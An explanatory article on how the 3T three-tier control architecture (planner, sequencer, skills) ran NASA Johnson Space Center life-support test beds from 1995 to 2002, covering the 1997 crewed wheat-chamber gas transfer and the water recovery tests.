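# Autonomous control of NASA Johnson Space Center life-support test beds with the 3T architecture

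## What were the Johnson Space Center life-support tests, and who ran them?

Between 1995 and 2002, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston tested experimental life-support equipment for long space missions, using software built on a control architecture called 3T to help run it. The name refers to three tiers that run at the same time: a planner, a sequencer that chooses procedures, and a layer of small programs that read sensors and drive devices. The equipment included a chamber of wheat, which absorbed the carbon dioxide people breathed out and gave off oxygen, and a chain of processors that turned waste water into drinking water. In 1997 the software moved gases between four people and the wheat. In 2001 and 2002 it ran the water equipment around the clock, including nights and weekends when nobody was in the laboratory.

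### Why recycled air and water are hard to control

Regenerative life support recovers usable products from the waste of people and other organisms. In *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues give the examples of converting carbon dioxide to oxygen and recovering potable water from waste water. Finn wrote *A Survey of Life Support System Automation and Control* (1993) at a different NASA center, before the Johnson tests. The survey describes life support on earlier spacecraft as fairly simple equipment that did not regenerate waste and that people controlled mainly by adjusting valves and switches by hand.

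The main argument for recycling is that it reduces the weight of supplies. In *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery estimated that the water system then planned for the International Space Station would need roughly 3,000 pounds of replacement filters, membranes and similar parts a year. They projected that the Johnson design would need 250 pounds and half the power. They worked on the Johnson system themselves, but it is plausible that it would need fewer supplies and less power. It is also harder to control.

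Part of the difficulty is that the systems respond slowly, so it can take a long time to see whether a command worked. In the 2001 water system, a valve took three or four seconds to turn, and the heaters in one subsystem took five minutes to warm the air passing through it. Bonasso and colleagues often waited days or weeks to learn whether a change to the system as a whole had helped. But Dewberry, in *The Environmental Control and Life Support System Advanced Automation Project Phase 1*, saw long reaction times as a reason to automate, because they give software more time to work out a strategy and to detect or prevent a fault.

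Reserves are also small. A large tank of spare oxygen would absorb a mismatch between what a crop gives off and what a crew breathes, but tanks are heavy, and Finn expected long missions to have smaller buffers and recycle more. With small reserves, trouble in one subsystem soon affects the next. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian, in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, describe air, water, food, waste and crew as all affecting one another, so that a small change in one place can have large effects elsewhere. Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, is more guarded, saying only that engineers have thought such tight coupling requires an overall supervisory controller.

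Kortenkamp and colleagues point out that the whole system's behavior drifts as plants and people adapt and filters clog, so a controller has to adjust while the system is running. The bacteria in the Johnson water processor needed one to two months to form working colonies and could not go more than five or six hours without feed water. When a crew is breathing the air the system produces, operators can experiment with control settings only within guaranteed safety margins.

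### Consoles and shifts

Before 3T controlled any equipment at Johnson, test engineers sat at a console in a control room, where they continuously monitored the life-support systems and sent commands. *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (Schreckenghost et al., 1998) describes their software as traditional process control software that was "manually intensive" because engineers had to keep watching it and frequently adjust its settings.

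The published accounts disagree about how many hours a day people monitored the tests. Schreckenghost and colleagues report two eight-hour shifts a day in earlier tests. Similarly, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues say in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (1998) that engineers spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation. But Bonasso and colleagues describe a 24-hour watch in three eight-hour shifts in all the tests before the integrated water test. The figures may count different groups of people, since the three-shift figure covers the whole test team, including those who looked after equipment that 3T did not control. Any later claim about saved labor depends on which figure is used, because two shifts come to 112 hours a week and three to 168.

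Neither level of staffing would be practical on a distant mission. Dorais and colleagues note that dozens of people monitored a space shuttle's systems around the clock during flight. One plan for a 600-day stay on Mars allowed each crew member about an hour a day for monitoring, inspection, calibration, maintenance and repair combined.

### Four uses of the software

Johnson Space Center ran four tests with people sealed inside chambers. Packham, who commanded the last crew, explains in *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project* that the program began as the Early Human Testing Initiative and later became the Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project. Barta (2016), in *The Lunar Mars Life Support Test Project*, lists a 15-day test with one person, then tests of 30, 60 and 91 days with crews of four. The 3T software was used in the first and last tests, and the controls team then applied it to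 water recovery. Most of the dates below come from Bonasso and colleagues, but those for the software in 1997 come from Schreckenghost and colleagues.

| Test | Dates | What the software did | Did people live on the output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat and one person | 15 days in summer 1995 | Monitored the crop's climate and nutrients and issued warnings | Yes, one person breathed air that the wheat renewed, but the software did not control the supply |
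| Wheat and four people | 91 days in 1997; software ran October 6 to December 19 | Controlled the transfer of oxygen and carbon dioxide | Yes, the wheat provided oxygen for about one of the four |
| Biological water processor alone | From summer 1999, for 12 months or 450 days | Controlled one subsystem | No |
| Integrated water recovery system | First two subsystems from April 2000; all four from January 2001; end on April 15, 2002 | Controlled the subsystems and their connections | No, volunteers donated waste water and there was no crew |

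In the 1995 test, one person lived in an airlock next to a growth chamber that held 11.2 square meters of wheat, about 22,000 plants by Packham's count. *Control of Air Revitalization Using Plants* (1996) reports that the team planted the wheat on July 24, 1995, and that the test subject entered on day 17 of the crop's growth and stayed for 15 days, 1 hour and 20 minutes. According to Barta, the team chose this period because it expected the wheat to absorb more carbon dioxide and produce more oxygen than one person required.

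The team then tried three ways of keeping the air in balance. For the first six days, the wheat grew under full light and took up carbon dioxide faster than the person exhaled it, so equipment injected extra carbon dioxide and removed surplus oxygen. From day 7 to day 12, a controller continuously adjusted the lamps to hold carbon dioxide at its setpoint, or target level, which slowed photosynthesis to match the person's breathing. For the last three days, the team fixed the lamps at an intermediate level, switched off automated control, and let the supply of exhaled carbon dioxide limit photosynthesis. Balancing carbon dioxide did not quite balance oxygen, which Barta reports slowly fell in the cabin during both later periods.

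3T apparently did none of that regulation, since Bonasso and colleagues describe the software as only monitoring and issuing warnings in 1995. Consistent with this, Kortenkamp and colleagues start with 1997 when they describe their first experiences with autonomous control. The 1995 test therefore provides evidence about wheat and about the controls team's first contact with life support, but very little about whether 3T could control anything.

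In 1997 the 3T software controlled systems that a crew depended on. Four people lived in a sealed chamber, 6 meters in diameter according to Packham and thirty feet according to Bonasso and colleagues, while wheat grew in a separate one. Physical and chemical equipment renewed the air for three people and the wheat renewed it for the fourth. Over the whole test the wheat removed carbon dioxide for an average of 1.1 people, according to measurements in *Performance of Wheat for Air Revitalization and Food Production* (1998). *Biological and Physical-Chemical Life Support Systems Integration* (1998) describes the test as the first in the American space program to combine biological with physical-chemical recovery of air, water and solid waste for a crew of four over 91 days. Dorais and colleagues report that the 3T software ran continuously for 73 days, so it was absent for about a fifth of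 the test. The crew was in constant contact with a control room.

The single-subsystem water test lasted 450 days according to Bonasso and colleagues, but 12 months according to Schreckenghost and colleagues. A test of either length that started in summer 1999 would have run past April 2000, when the integrated test began with a biological processor of the same kind. Either the two tests overlapped or the counts include some of the same days.

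The integrated test began in stages because the bacteria were slow to establish themselves. The controls team suggested starting the biological processor and the reverse osmosis unit, which removes inorganic material, while the other two subsystems were still under construction. The formal test of all four began in January 2001. The resin beds at the end of the chain lasted so much longer than expected that the water team cut them to a third of their size and restarted the test in March. This is probably why Schreckenghost and colleagues date the test from spring 2001. The planned program ended on December 25, 2001, but the equipment kept running until April 2002 for an outside study of antibiotics.

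Volunteers at Johnson gave urine, showered, and washed their hands with the type of soap planned for the space station. A computer weighed and recorded each donation before sending it to the feed tank, and staff added prepared solutions to simulate the moisture in exhaled breath. This made the waste water realistic, but the stakes were lower than in 1997 because no crew depended on the water. A control failure could still kill the bacteria or ruin a membrane.

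### Two teams

Engineers in Johnson's Crew and Thermal Systems Division designed the life-support equipment and decided the purpose of each test. In the water tests, they included microbiologists and chemical engineers. A controls team in the center's robotics division supplied the software. The team's background was in robots that had never run for more than a few hours at a time. By 2002, most of its members worked for Metrica, a contractor with a research arm called TRACLabs.

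For the tests of 1995 and 1997, the controls team had to connect 3T to existing software and hardware. From 1999 the team sat in on the design of the water equipment and had some influence over the choice of parts, but did not make the final decision. Bonasso and colleagues recount what they call a typical exchange, from a meeting in the winter of 1999 at which a mechanical engineer proposed pumps that gave no feedback on their speed. The controls engineer objected that the software would have to infer from pressure in the tubes whether a pump had responded, which would take three to five minutes. Another engineer worked out that the pressure could not rise dangerously in that time, and the manager of the water system chose the pumps.

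Most published accounts of how well 3T performed come from the people who built it. Packham and Barta write about the crew, the crops and the equipment, so they can more readily confirm the circumstances of the tests than how well the software worked.

The controls team's stated aim was to relieve test engineers of routine work and constant monitoring, without replacing them, so that they could do what people do better. Schreckenghost and colleagues recognized from the start that someone who rarely handles a system knows less about its current state and may lose the skill to deal with a fault. They also judged that unattended equipment and engineers working from their offices would be too radical a change for the test organization to accept at once. They set out first to show, inside the control room, that automation was reliable enough to be worth having.

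### What "autonomy" means in these tests

Autonomy here is the ability of software to carry out control tasks without a person commanding each step. It comes in degrees, and "level of autonomy" can refer to several quite different things. Dorais and colleagues distinguish four, using an uncrewed rover as their example:

- How complex the commands are. "Find evidence of layers in a rock" demands more than "go straight 10 meters".
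- How many subsystems the software controls. A rover that handles both its driving and its instruments has more autonomy than one that handles either alone.
- When the software may override a person, for instance to refuse a command that would damage the rover.
- How long it can run by itself, a year or a day.

A system can rank high on one of these senses and low on another. The 1999 software ran a single water processor for a year or more without using the planner, while the 1997 software ran for 73 days and used the planner to schedule harvests and waste burning. Bonasso and colleagues call the water recovery system "completely autonomous", but Schreckenghost and colleagues call the same system "semiautonomous", even though the two papers share three authors. I would read little into either adjective without knowing which of the four senses is meant.

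Adjustable control autonomy is the ability to reassign control tasks between software and people while the system is running. For example, an engineer might take over one pump to clean it and leave the software controlling everything else. This differs from the common arrangement, in which the user must run the whole system either automatically or by hand.

In supervisory monitoring, a person checks the automated system from time to time, does other work in between, and steps in when something falls outside what the software can handle. That person can be on site, as in 1997, when the test rules allowed engineers to monitor and command the equipment only from the control room. Unattended operation, with nobody present and an on-call engineer checking remotely, became normal in February 2001, a month after all four water subsystems began running together.

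## How does the 3T architecture divide the work of control?

The 3T architecture divides control among a planner, a sequencer and small device programs called skills, according to how fast each must act and how far it must look ahead. Each tier runs at its own pace, so a skill can operate a valve without waiting for the planner to finish a long calculation.

### Origin in mobile robots

This division came out of an argument among robot builders in the 1980s. Until about 1985, most of them wanted a robot's software to model its surroundings, work out a complete plan, and then carry it out. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, gives two reasons this worked badly. Planning was slow, so the surroundings could change before the plan was ready. And if one step had an unexpected result, the robot carried on with steps that no longer fitted the situation. Gat calls this "running researcher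 syndrome", because somebody had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

In 1986 Rodney Brooks introduced a design that connected sensors to motors through simple behaviors and used no plans. These robots moved quickly, but Hexmoor and Kortenkamp note that they could not easily direct their reactions toward several long-range goals. The robots also stored as little information as possible, which made them depend heavily on their sensors. Gat gives the example of a sonar pulse that glances off a smooth wall and never returns. The wall seems to vanish, but a robot with a record of it could still avoid it.

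At least three groups then arrived, more or less independently, at the same compromise, with quick reactive control at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer to connect them. One of them, Peter Bonasso's group, later adopted a sequencer that James Firby had described in his 1989 Yale thesis. It runs stored procedures called reactive action packages, or RAPs, and the version of the three-layer design that uses RAPs became known as 3T. According to *Modularity and Design in Reactive Intelligence*, three-layer designs came to dominate autonomous robotics, so the controls team at Johnson was applying a fairly mainstream design to unusual equipment.

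The bottom two tiers of 3T could do useful work without the planner, both in life support and on some of the robots used to develop the architecture. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) describes two such robots. One at Johnson searched a laboratory for people in shirts of a given color and tried to recognize their faces, for thirty or forty minutes at a time. Another, at the University of Chicago, picked up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials and could run for several hours. A simulated robot that maintained a space station did use the planner, and so did a robot at the MITRE Corporation, which used it to find a new route to an elevator when something blocked a hallway.

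### What each tier does

The cycle times in the table come from Bonasso, Firby and colleagues and apply to robots. The second column partly follows Gat, who explains the layers by their use of memory. The bottom layer keeps almost none, the middle layer stores information about the past, and the top layer makes predictions.

| Tier | Information it works from | Cycle time | What it sends down | What it sends up |
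| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | Goals, resources, deadlines and predicted states | Seconds to tens of seconds | Tasks, when they fall due | Nothing, since it takes its goals from people |
| Sequencer | A memory of current and past states, and a library of procedures | Tenths of a second | Instructions to switch skills on and off | The results of tasks |
| Skills | Current sensor readings | Milliseconds | Signals to pumps, valves and motors | Notice that a particular state has come about |

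#### Skills

A skill achieves or maintains some state of the world if it runs in the right circumstances. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues give the example of grasping a handle, which works only if the robot is already in front of one. Each skill has a description of its inputs and outputs. While a skill is on, it keeps recalculating its outputs from the latest inputs. It also has short routines that run when the system starts and when the sequencer switches the skill on or off. The skill manager connects the outputs of one skill to the inputs of another and handles messages to and from the sequencer.

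The water recovery system had three main types of skill: actions, which change something, such as the position of a valve; queries, which return a reading at once; and events, which wait until a condition is true and then notify the sequencer. The system's four subsystems had more than 200 sensors and actuators in total, and Bonasso and colleagues gave each subsystem its own skill manager, running on its own processor. Each manager also had a device skill, which collected all the sensor values, passed commands to the hardware, and broadcast the readings for display and logging.

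#### The sequencer

A RAP describes how to do one task under various circumstances. It can include a test for whether the task has succeeded, and it has one or more methods. Each method lists the steps to take and may begin with a context, which states when the method applies. In an example from the 1997 paper, a robot has to attach itself to the hull of a spacecraft. The sequencer chooses a method that uses a magnet if the hull contains iron, and one that uses a gripper otherwise.

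The sequencer takes a task from its agenda, finds a method whose context matches the current state, and replaces the task with the steps of that method. Many of these steps are themselves RAPs, so the process repeats until it reaches primitive actions, which switch on individual skills. The choice of skills also affects what a sensor reading means. An abstract in *Lessons Learned from Implemented Software Architectures for Physical Agents* (1995), a symposium collection, gives the example of a robot whose forward sensor detects something close by, which could be an obstacle or the ticket counter the robot is trying to reach.

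The sequencer can run a procedure for unloading a camera or turning a valve, but it cannot compare possible futures or decide how to allocate a scarce resource.

#### The planner

For the top tier, the controls team used a hierarchical planner from MITRE called the Adversarial Planner, or AP. It breaks a goal into smaller goals until it reaches tasks that the sequencer can carry out, which in 3T are the highest-level RAPs. The planner can treat "go to the site" as one step and leave the details to the sequencer, which greatly reduces the number of possibilities it has to search. AP can also assign tasks to different machines or people. Its name comes from its original use, in which it had to account for an opponent's actions. On a robot, the same method can account for a nearby person, or even nature, undoing part of a plan.

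Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso call the planner essential to the 91-day test of 1997, but found they needed finer timing and more exact control over when activities started and stopped (*Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution*, 1998). A related proposal by Leon, Kortenkamp and Schreckenghost, *A Planning, Scheduling and Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*, combines the planner with a general scheduler and a separate crop planner. In the integrated water test, engineers mostly did the planner's job.

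#### Deciding where a task belongs

Many tasks could go in more than one tier. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues suggest four considerations, which they call preliminary, for placing them. A task that must repeat very quickly, such as avoiding obstacles, should be a skill, but a slow calculation belongs in a higher tier because it would hold up the other skills. A task that needs a lot of data, such as an image, should also be a skill, because only short messages pass between the skills and the sequencer. Choosing among methods belongs in the sequencer, and looking ahead and allocating resources belong in the planner, because those tiers already have the machinery for them. Anything a person may want to modify during operation should go in the sequencer or the planner.

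Because the messages are short, the tiers can run on different computers. In the water laboratory, the skills were C programs on a rack of processors, and the sequencer was a Lisp program on a separate workstation. But control of the equipment then depended on the network between them.

### Following a command down and back up

Schreckenghost and colleagues describe the flow of control in life support as five steps. In the 1997 paper, the space station robot's developers illustrate the three tiers by following a single task through all of them.

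1. People give the planner goals, and it produces a plan of tasks in time order. A supervisor has asked for repairs at several sites, and the plan begins with a trip to the first one.
2. When the task falls due, the planner passes it to the sequencer, where it corresponds to a single high-level RAP for navigation.
3. The sequencer breaks the RAP into primitive actions, and the skill manager runs the matching skills. The sequencer also switches on an event that watches for the end of the robot's docking arm to come close enough to the site.
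4. When this happens, the event notifies the sequencer, which records in its memory that the robot is at the site. The record satisfies the RAP's test for success, so the sequencer ends the procedure.
5. The result passes from the sequencer's memory to the planner's. The planner marks the task as complete and moves on to the next.

Schreckenghost and colleagues describe all three tiers as "closed loop", meaning that each checks the effects of its commands. A procedure can end early if it runs out of time or if the planner has changed the plan.

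### How the software turned a valve

Bonasso and colleagues published part of the code for the water system's reverse osmosis unit, including everything needed to turn a valve. The unit has a motorized process valve whose primary, secondary and purge positions correspond to stages of the unit's cycle. A second motorized valve controls where water leaving the unit goes, and its positions are the post-processing system, a tank, and reject. Either valve can also be off.

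Three skills handle these valves. The query reads a valve's position from three electrical lines, one for each working position. If exactly one line is high, the valve is in the corresponding position, and if all three are low, it is off. Any other pattern counts as unknown. The action turns the valve by setting one of three output lines high and the other two low. The event waits until the input lines show the position the sequencer commanded.

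The RAP that combines them is short. Suppose the sequencer needs the process valve in the purge position:

1. It first checks the valve's present position. If the valve is already at purge, the task has succeeded and the sequencer sends no command.
2. If not, it switches on the skill that turns the valve.
3. It waits for the event that confirms the new position.
4. Once the confirmation arrives, it switches the skill off again.
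5. If the confirmation does not arrive within a time limit, the procedure stops waiting and fails. The procedure that called it sets the limit.

The procedure succeeds only if the sensors show the valve in the right position; sending the command is not enough. If an engineer has already turned the valve by hand, the sequencer finds it in place and continues. Bonasso and colleagues later relied on this when they restarted the system after a stoppage, because the sequencer could skip steps whose results were already in place.

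The check can be wrong if the sensors are faulty. The three input lines offer some protection, because if one sticks high while the valve is in another position, two lines will be high and the query will return "unknown". But if the position switches came loose from the valve and turned without it, the software would record a success while water flowed the wrong way. When the time limit expires, the software also cannot distinguish a slow valve from a jammed one.

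### How the software purged the reverse osmosis unit

Reverse osmosis forces water through membranes at high pressure and leaves a concentrated brine. A purge sends this brine to the air evaporation system, which recovers more water from it. In the published code, the purge is one method of a higher-level RAP that starts whichever stage of the cycle comes next.

This RAP has several methods, and the sequencer chooses between them by checking their contexts. The published purge method applies only when the stage to start is the purge and the outlet valve is open to the post-processing system. Its context also looks up the feed pump's normal speed and the usual time limit for the steps.

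When both conditions hold, the sequencer carries out five steps in order:

1. Start the main feed pump at its normal speed.
2. Stop the recirculation pump.
3. Turn the outlet valve to reject, which relieves the pressure downstream.
4. Turn the process valve to purge.
5. Turn the outlet valve to the tank position.

Each of the last three steps uses the turn-valve procedure, with its own check, confirmation and time limit. At three or four seconds per valve, the three steps would take about ten seconds. The order matters because the outlet has to relieve the pressure before the process valve moves. If the outlet valve never reaches reject, the sequence does not continue to the purge position, whereas it would if the software sent commands on a timer and assumed they had worked.

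The purge also shows why the developers wanted a sequencer between the skills and the planner. A skill that turns a valve contains nothing about the stages of reverse osmosis, and a planner that had to consider every valve would have far more steps to search. Writing the five steps once, as a stored procedure, avoids both problems, but somebody has to anticipate when each method will apply. Bonasso and colleagues found that this work grew when they connected the subsystems. The procedure for pumping water out of the air evaporation system's condensate tank had two methods when that subsystem ran alone. Connecting it to the others required five more, and the team had to rewrite the original two.

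### Cognizant failure

Gat recommends that programs in the bottom layer "fail cognizantly". Any program can fail on a real robot, so designers should try to make programs that always detect when they have failed, which lets another part of the system respond. Bonasso and colleagues apply this principle to all of 3T and credit it with much of the software's ability to run autonomously.

Each tier responds differently to failure. The skills notify the sequencer when they fail to achieve or maintain a required state. The sequencer then tries another method for the same task, and if nothing works, it puts the equipment into a safe condition. The planner can produce a new plan that accounts for what the lower tiers could not do. If a valve jams, for example, the turn-valve procedure reaches its time limit, and the sequencer looks for another way to carry out the larger task. If it finds none,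 it shuts down or isolates the subsystem.

The simulated space station robot shows all of these responses. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues let users introduce faults while it was working. When an attachment point failed, the sequencer selected another from a list. Sometimes the new point also suited the next job, so the planner dropped the move it had scheduled. When an arm failed, the sequencer used the other arm and the planner changed its later assignments. After more serious faults, the planner cancelled all the tasks at a site, and after enough of them it cancelled the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

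This is good evidence that the mechanism works for faults its designers had in mind, since they chose which faults users could introduce. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism works for a water processor containing living bacteria. Bonasso and colleagues do not report how often the water software recovered by switching to another method, so readers cannot tell how much of its running time was due to cognizant failure and how much to equipment that kept working.

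This approach cannot handle some failures. The most important is a tier that stops running, because it can no longer report the problem. 3T's tiers report failures upward, so the sequencer can respond when a skill fails, but if the sequencer itself stops, the skills below it continue with their last instructions. This happened during the water test, when corrupted network data stopped the sequencer. The team then added watchdog timers so that each skill manager would detect when the sequencer stopped communicating and protect its own subsystem.

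Losing the sequencer could also disable some of the protection against other faults. At least one of the water system's automatic shutdowns, the one for low pressure in the biological processor, was a RAP and could not run without the sequencer. A sequencer failure could therefore leave a pump unsupervised and disable the procedure for stopping it.

A skill that gets stuck raises a similar problem. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues acknowledge that the software could not interrupt a skill, so developers could ask for a skill to run at a certain frequency but could not enforce it. None of their robot tasks had needed such a guarantee.

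The software also cannot detect a failure that no sensor registers or that nobody has written a test for. The water team's pumps without speed feedback are a mild case, because the software could still infer a failure, but only after several minutes.

### Replacing procedures while the system runs

The sequencer is an interpreter, so it reads procedures as data when it needs them. The RAPs are stored in a library, and whenever a task comes up, the sequencer puts a working copy of the relevant one on the agenda. An engineer could therefore save a new version in the library while the equipment was running, and the sequencer would use it the next time the task came up. A copy already on the agenda would presumably stay the same.

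Skills were harder to change because they were compiled programs. To alter one, the controls team had to recompile it and restart the skill manager for that subsystem. The subsystem was without control only for the few seconds it needed to reconnect, and the other three subsystems could keep running.

The difference matters more for a water processor than for a robot, because a robot that runs for an afternoon can wait until evening for new software, but stopping a biological system for long can kill the bacteria. Engineers also learn things about the equipment over a test of many months that they could not have known when they wrote the procedures. But an error in a new procedure can reach working equipment without any stop that might reveal it. Bonasso and colleagues first tested new RAPs in their own laboratory with "virtual skills", Lisp programs connected to a simulation of the hardware.

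The team had used the same method to write the original procedures before the water hardware was ready. Some members wrote RAPs against the simulation and showed the results to the water engineers on a laptop, while others wrote the real skills as the hardware specifications became firm. The initial software took about four and a half months, with roughly a month for each subsystem and two weeks to test them together. The tiers seem to have let people work in parallel while the equipment's design was still changing, although there is no comparison with another development method.

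### Why use a robot architecture for fixed equipment?

Bonasso and colleagues considered the move to life support straightforward because they regarded the equipment as an "immobot", or immobile robot. A water processor does not move, but it has sensors and actuators, its surroundings can change unexpectedly, and a command may not have the intended effect. The controls team also already had the software, and by the time of the 1997 robotics paper had used the bottom two tiers to control a simulation of gas exchange between a crew of three and a wheat crop. The skills set valve openings and lighting levels, monitored gas flows, and suggested activities for the crew.

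Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso give a more specific reason for the division in their account of managing oxygen. Some decisions are strategic, such as when to plant a crop and how much oxygen to save for burning waste. Others involve standard procedures, such as keeping the oxygen concentration in a cabin high enough for people but low enough to avoid a fire hazard. Below these is direct control of hardware, including what to do when a device does not switch on in time. These three groups correspond closely to the planner, the sequencer and the skills.

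Speed is a less convincing reason to use 3T for life-support equipment. Robots needed separate tiers largely because planners were too slow to keep them from hitting walls. Gat points out that "fast" and "slow" depend on how quickly the environment changes, and that a planner could in principle control the machine directly if the environment changed slowly enough. In the water system, a typical reverse osmosis cycle took four and a half hours, so a planner that needs tens of seconds would be quick enough for much of the work. The stronger reasons for using 3T are that it separates simple device control from long procedures, checks the results of its commands, and lets engineers change the procedures without stopping everything.

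Slow equipment also required a different style of procedure. On a robot, a typical sequence switches on a skill, waits for the confirming event, and continues. This pattern did not suit an oxygen concentrator that took a minute and a half to reach working speed, or heaters that took several times longer. Bonasso and colleagues therefore wrote most of the water procedures as steps that activated a device and separate monitors that checked for the result.

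## What did the software control in the 91-day crewed test of 1997?

In the 91-day test, the 3T software controlled the movement of oxygen and carbon dioxide between a crew chamber, a wheat chamber, an airlock and several tanks. The controls team called the equipment and its software the product gas transfer (PGT) system, but the team's 1998 conference paper calls the software Interchamber Monitoring and Control (IMC). The planner did more in this test than in the later water tests because it had to fit harvests and waste burning around the daily transfer of gas. Equipment outside 3T's control renewed most of the crew's air and recovered their water.

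### The chambers and the gases

Two men and two women lived in the crew chamber. Hatfield (1999), in *NASA's Advanced Life Support Program*, calls it the 20-foot chamber. That matches Packham's figure of 6 meters for its diameter and suggests that the thirty feet in Bonasso and colleagues is a mistake.

*Performance of the Physicochemical Air Revitalization System* (Brasseaux, Graf and colleagues, 1998) reports that physical and chemical equipment provided about 75 percent of the air renewal. Hatfield's diagram of the earlier 30-day test shows how this equipment worked. One unit removed carbon dioxide from the air, another converted it into water and waste gases, and a third split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Barta's diagram of the 91-day test shows the same three units.

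Wheat in the separate 10-foot chamber removed the rest of the carbon dioxide. Measurements showed that it removed, on average, as much as 1.1 people produce. That is 27.5 percent for a crew of four, so the two figures agree closely.

The wheat chamber had an airlock, apparently the one where the 1995 test subject had lived. Kortenkamp and colleagues report that in 1997 the solid-waste incinerator drew air from this airlock and vented its exhaust back into it. Tanks stored oxygen and carbon dioxide, and Barta's diagram also shows bottles of both gases.

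The wheat was therefore the only regenerated source of oxygen for the software to manage, and both the crew and the incinerator used that oxygen. Only the wheat needed carbon dioxide, which could come from the crew's air, the incinerator's exhaust, or a pressurized bottle.

### Day-to-day gas transfer

Wheat growing in a sealed chamber uses up carbon dioxide and raises the oxygen level. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that the software injected carbon dioxide and removed oxygen to keep both gases at the setpoints the plants needed. Either an engineer or the software could change a setpoint while the system was running. The researchers do not give the setpoint values.

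Kortenkamp and colleagues mention PID control as one way for life-support hardware to hold a setpoint. A PID controller takes the error *e*, the difference between the setpoint and the measured value, and calculates how hard to drive a device:

*u* = *K*p·*e* + *K*i·∫*e* d*t* + *K*d·d*e*/d*t*

The three terms depend on the present error, the accumulated error, and how quickly the error is changing. Engineers tune the controller by adjusting the three constants. Kortenkamp and colleagues do not specify which devices in the 1997 test used PID control, but with any controller that works from a setpoint, the upper tiers can simply change the setpoint and leave the controller to work out the device commands.

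Oxygen removed from the plant chamber went into storage, and the software could send it to the crew or save it for the incinerator. People use oxygen fairly steadily. According to Kortenkamp and colleagues, the incinerator used it only during a burn, but much faster than people or any other life-support system. The wheat produced enough oxygen for about one person, too slowly to supply a burn, so the software had to build up a supply beforehand. Kortenkamp and colleagues also point out that a large chamber can act as a store, because a controller can lower its oxygen setpoint slightly, within safe limits, to set aside more oxygen for other activities.

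*Intelligent Control of Product Gas Transfer for Air Revitalization* (Schreckenghost, Edeen and colleagues, 1998) describes oxygen as a limited resource that 3T managed automatically. It also reports that the software selected among alternative control strategies. The supply of carbon dioxide to the wheat is probably one example of this. The software chose what the paper calls the "best available source" and configured the equipment to use it. The paper does not define "best", but a mission would presumably want to use recycled gas before opening a bottle. Hatfield's diagram labels one supply "carbon dioxide backup", which fits this order of preference.

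The sequencer could have made this choice with one method for each source, switching methods when the incinerator's exhaust ran out. The published descriptions do not include the actual procedure, but the choice would not have required the planner.

### The crop and incineration schedule

The wheat team planted the chamber in stages to make its oxygen output steadier. A single crop would have produced little oxygen as seedlings, much more at maturity, and none after harvest.

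According to Barta, the chamber had two sides with separate hydroponic systems, one using a standard nutrient solution and the other using nutrients recovered from the inedible parts of earlier wheat. Each side had four growing zones. The team paired each zone with one on the other side to make four quarters, and harvested and replanted one quarter at a time, about every 20 days. Schreckenghost and colleagues give the interval as 16 to 24 days.

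To stagger the quarters, the team had to end some of the first wheat crops early. In the staged plan in Barta's slides, the first crops in three of the quarters end after 18, 38 and 58 days, while the fourth grows for 82. Later crops were to grow for 83 days each.

Barta's chart of yields lists four crops seeded on July 23, 1997, and the rest on August 7, August 27, September 16, October 2, October 7 and October 21. The 3T software started on October 6, so only the last two seedings came after it began, although harvests continued later. To save money, the team did not replant the last quarter. The planner therefore managed a crop in a real chamber for less than the length of one full crop.

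The October dates are also less than 16 days apart, possibly because the team planted extra wheat to make up for crops it had lost to nutrient problems.

The crew's solid waste went into the incinerator more often, every four days during parts of the test, according to Schreckenghost and colleagues. Barta gives the total as 8.2 kilograms of feces. Equipment removed trace contaminants from the exhaust, and the carbon dioxide then went to the wheat. *Biological and Physical-Chemical Life Support Systems Integration* reports that this was the first use of a crew's fecal matter as a source of carbon in this way, and that the gas supported the plants for part of the test.

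### Why the schedule needed a planner

According to Bonasso and colleagues, the planner scheduled the incinerator burns, planting and harvests, and coordinated them with the day-to-day gas transfer. Kortenkamp and colleagues add that seed germination, plant growth, harvest and incineration required the software to configure and control the equipment differently. During a harvest, for example, the software had to avoid injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber because people were inside.

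Harvests and burns affected each other through shared gases, which is a better argument for a planner than the need to keep a calendar. A harvest removed a quarter of the growing area, and the replacement seedlings would produce little oxygen at first. A burn soon afterwards would still need its full supply, so a planner could start saving oxygen earlier or move the burn. The calendar alone would not justify a planner, because an engineer could have written out a regular schedule with a burn every four days and a harvest about every 20.

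Wheat harvests and incinerator burns may also have conflicted over the airlock. If people reached the wheat through it, they could hardly have done so while the incinerator was venting exhaust into it. The planner would then have had to schedule harvests and burns at different times, or at least avoid starting both at once.

Kortenkamp and colleagues do not compare the planner with a fixed timetable or with an engineer who adjusted the setpoints by hand before each burn, so their claim that the planner was essential rests on their judgment as the system's developers. I find the claim plausible for the oxygen supply but less so for the dates, which had to follow the wheat's growth and staff availability with or without the planner.

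### One incineration through the three tiers

The published accounts from the controls team report the main gas movements during a burn and the general way that commands passed through 3T. Combining them gives roughly the following sequence, in which the order of some steps is an inference:

1. The planner includes the burn in its plan, several days ahead if necessary. The software continues to supply the crew and the wheat, but also saves oxygen for the incinerator.
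2. Somebody carries the feces to the incinerator, since Barta's diagram marks this as a manual transfer. An engineer starts the incinerator's own control software and reconnects its data to 3T.
3. When the burn falls due, the planner changes the gas setpoints for the airlock and passes the task to the sequencer.
4. The sequencer selects a procedure that suits the current state of the tanks and chambers, and the skills carry out and confirm its steps, such as opening the path from the stored oxygen.
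5. The incinerator draws air from the airlock, burns the waste, and vents its exhaust into the airlock. The software can now select this exhaust as the source of carbon dioxide for the wheat.
6. Once the planner has marked the task as complete, the airlock presumably goes back to its ordinary setpoints.

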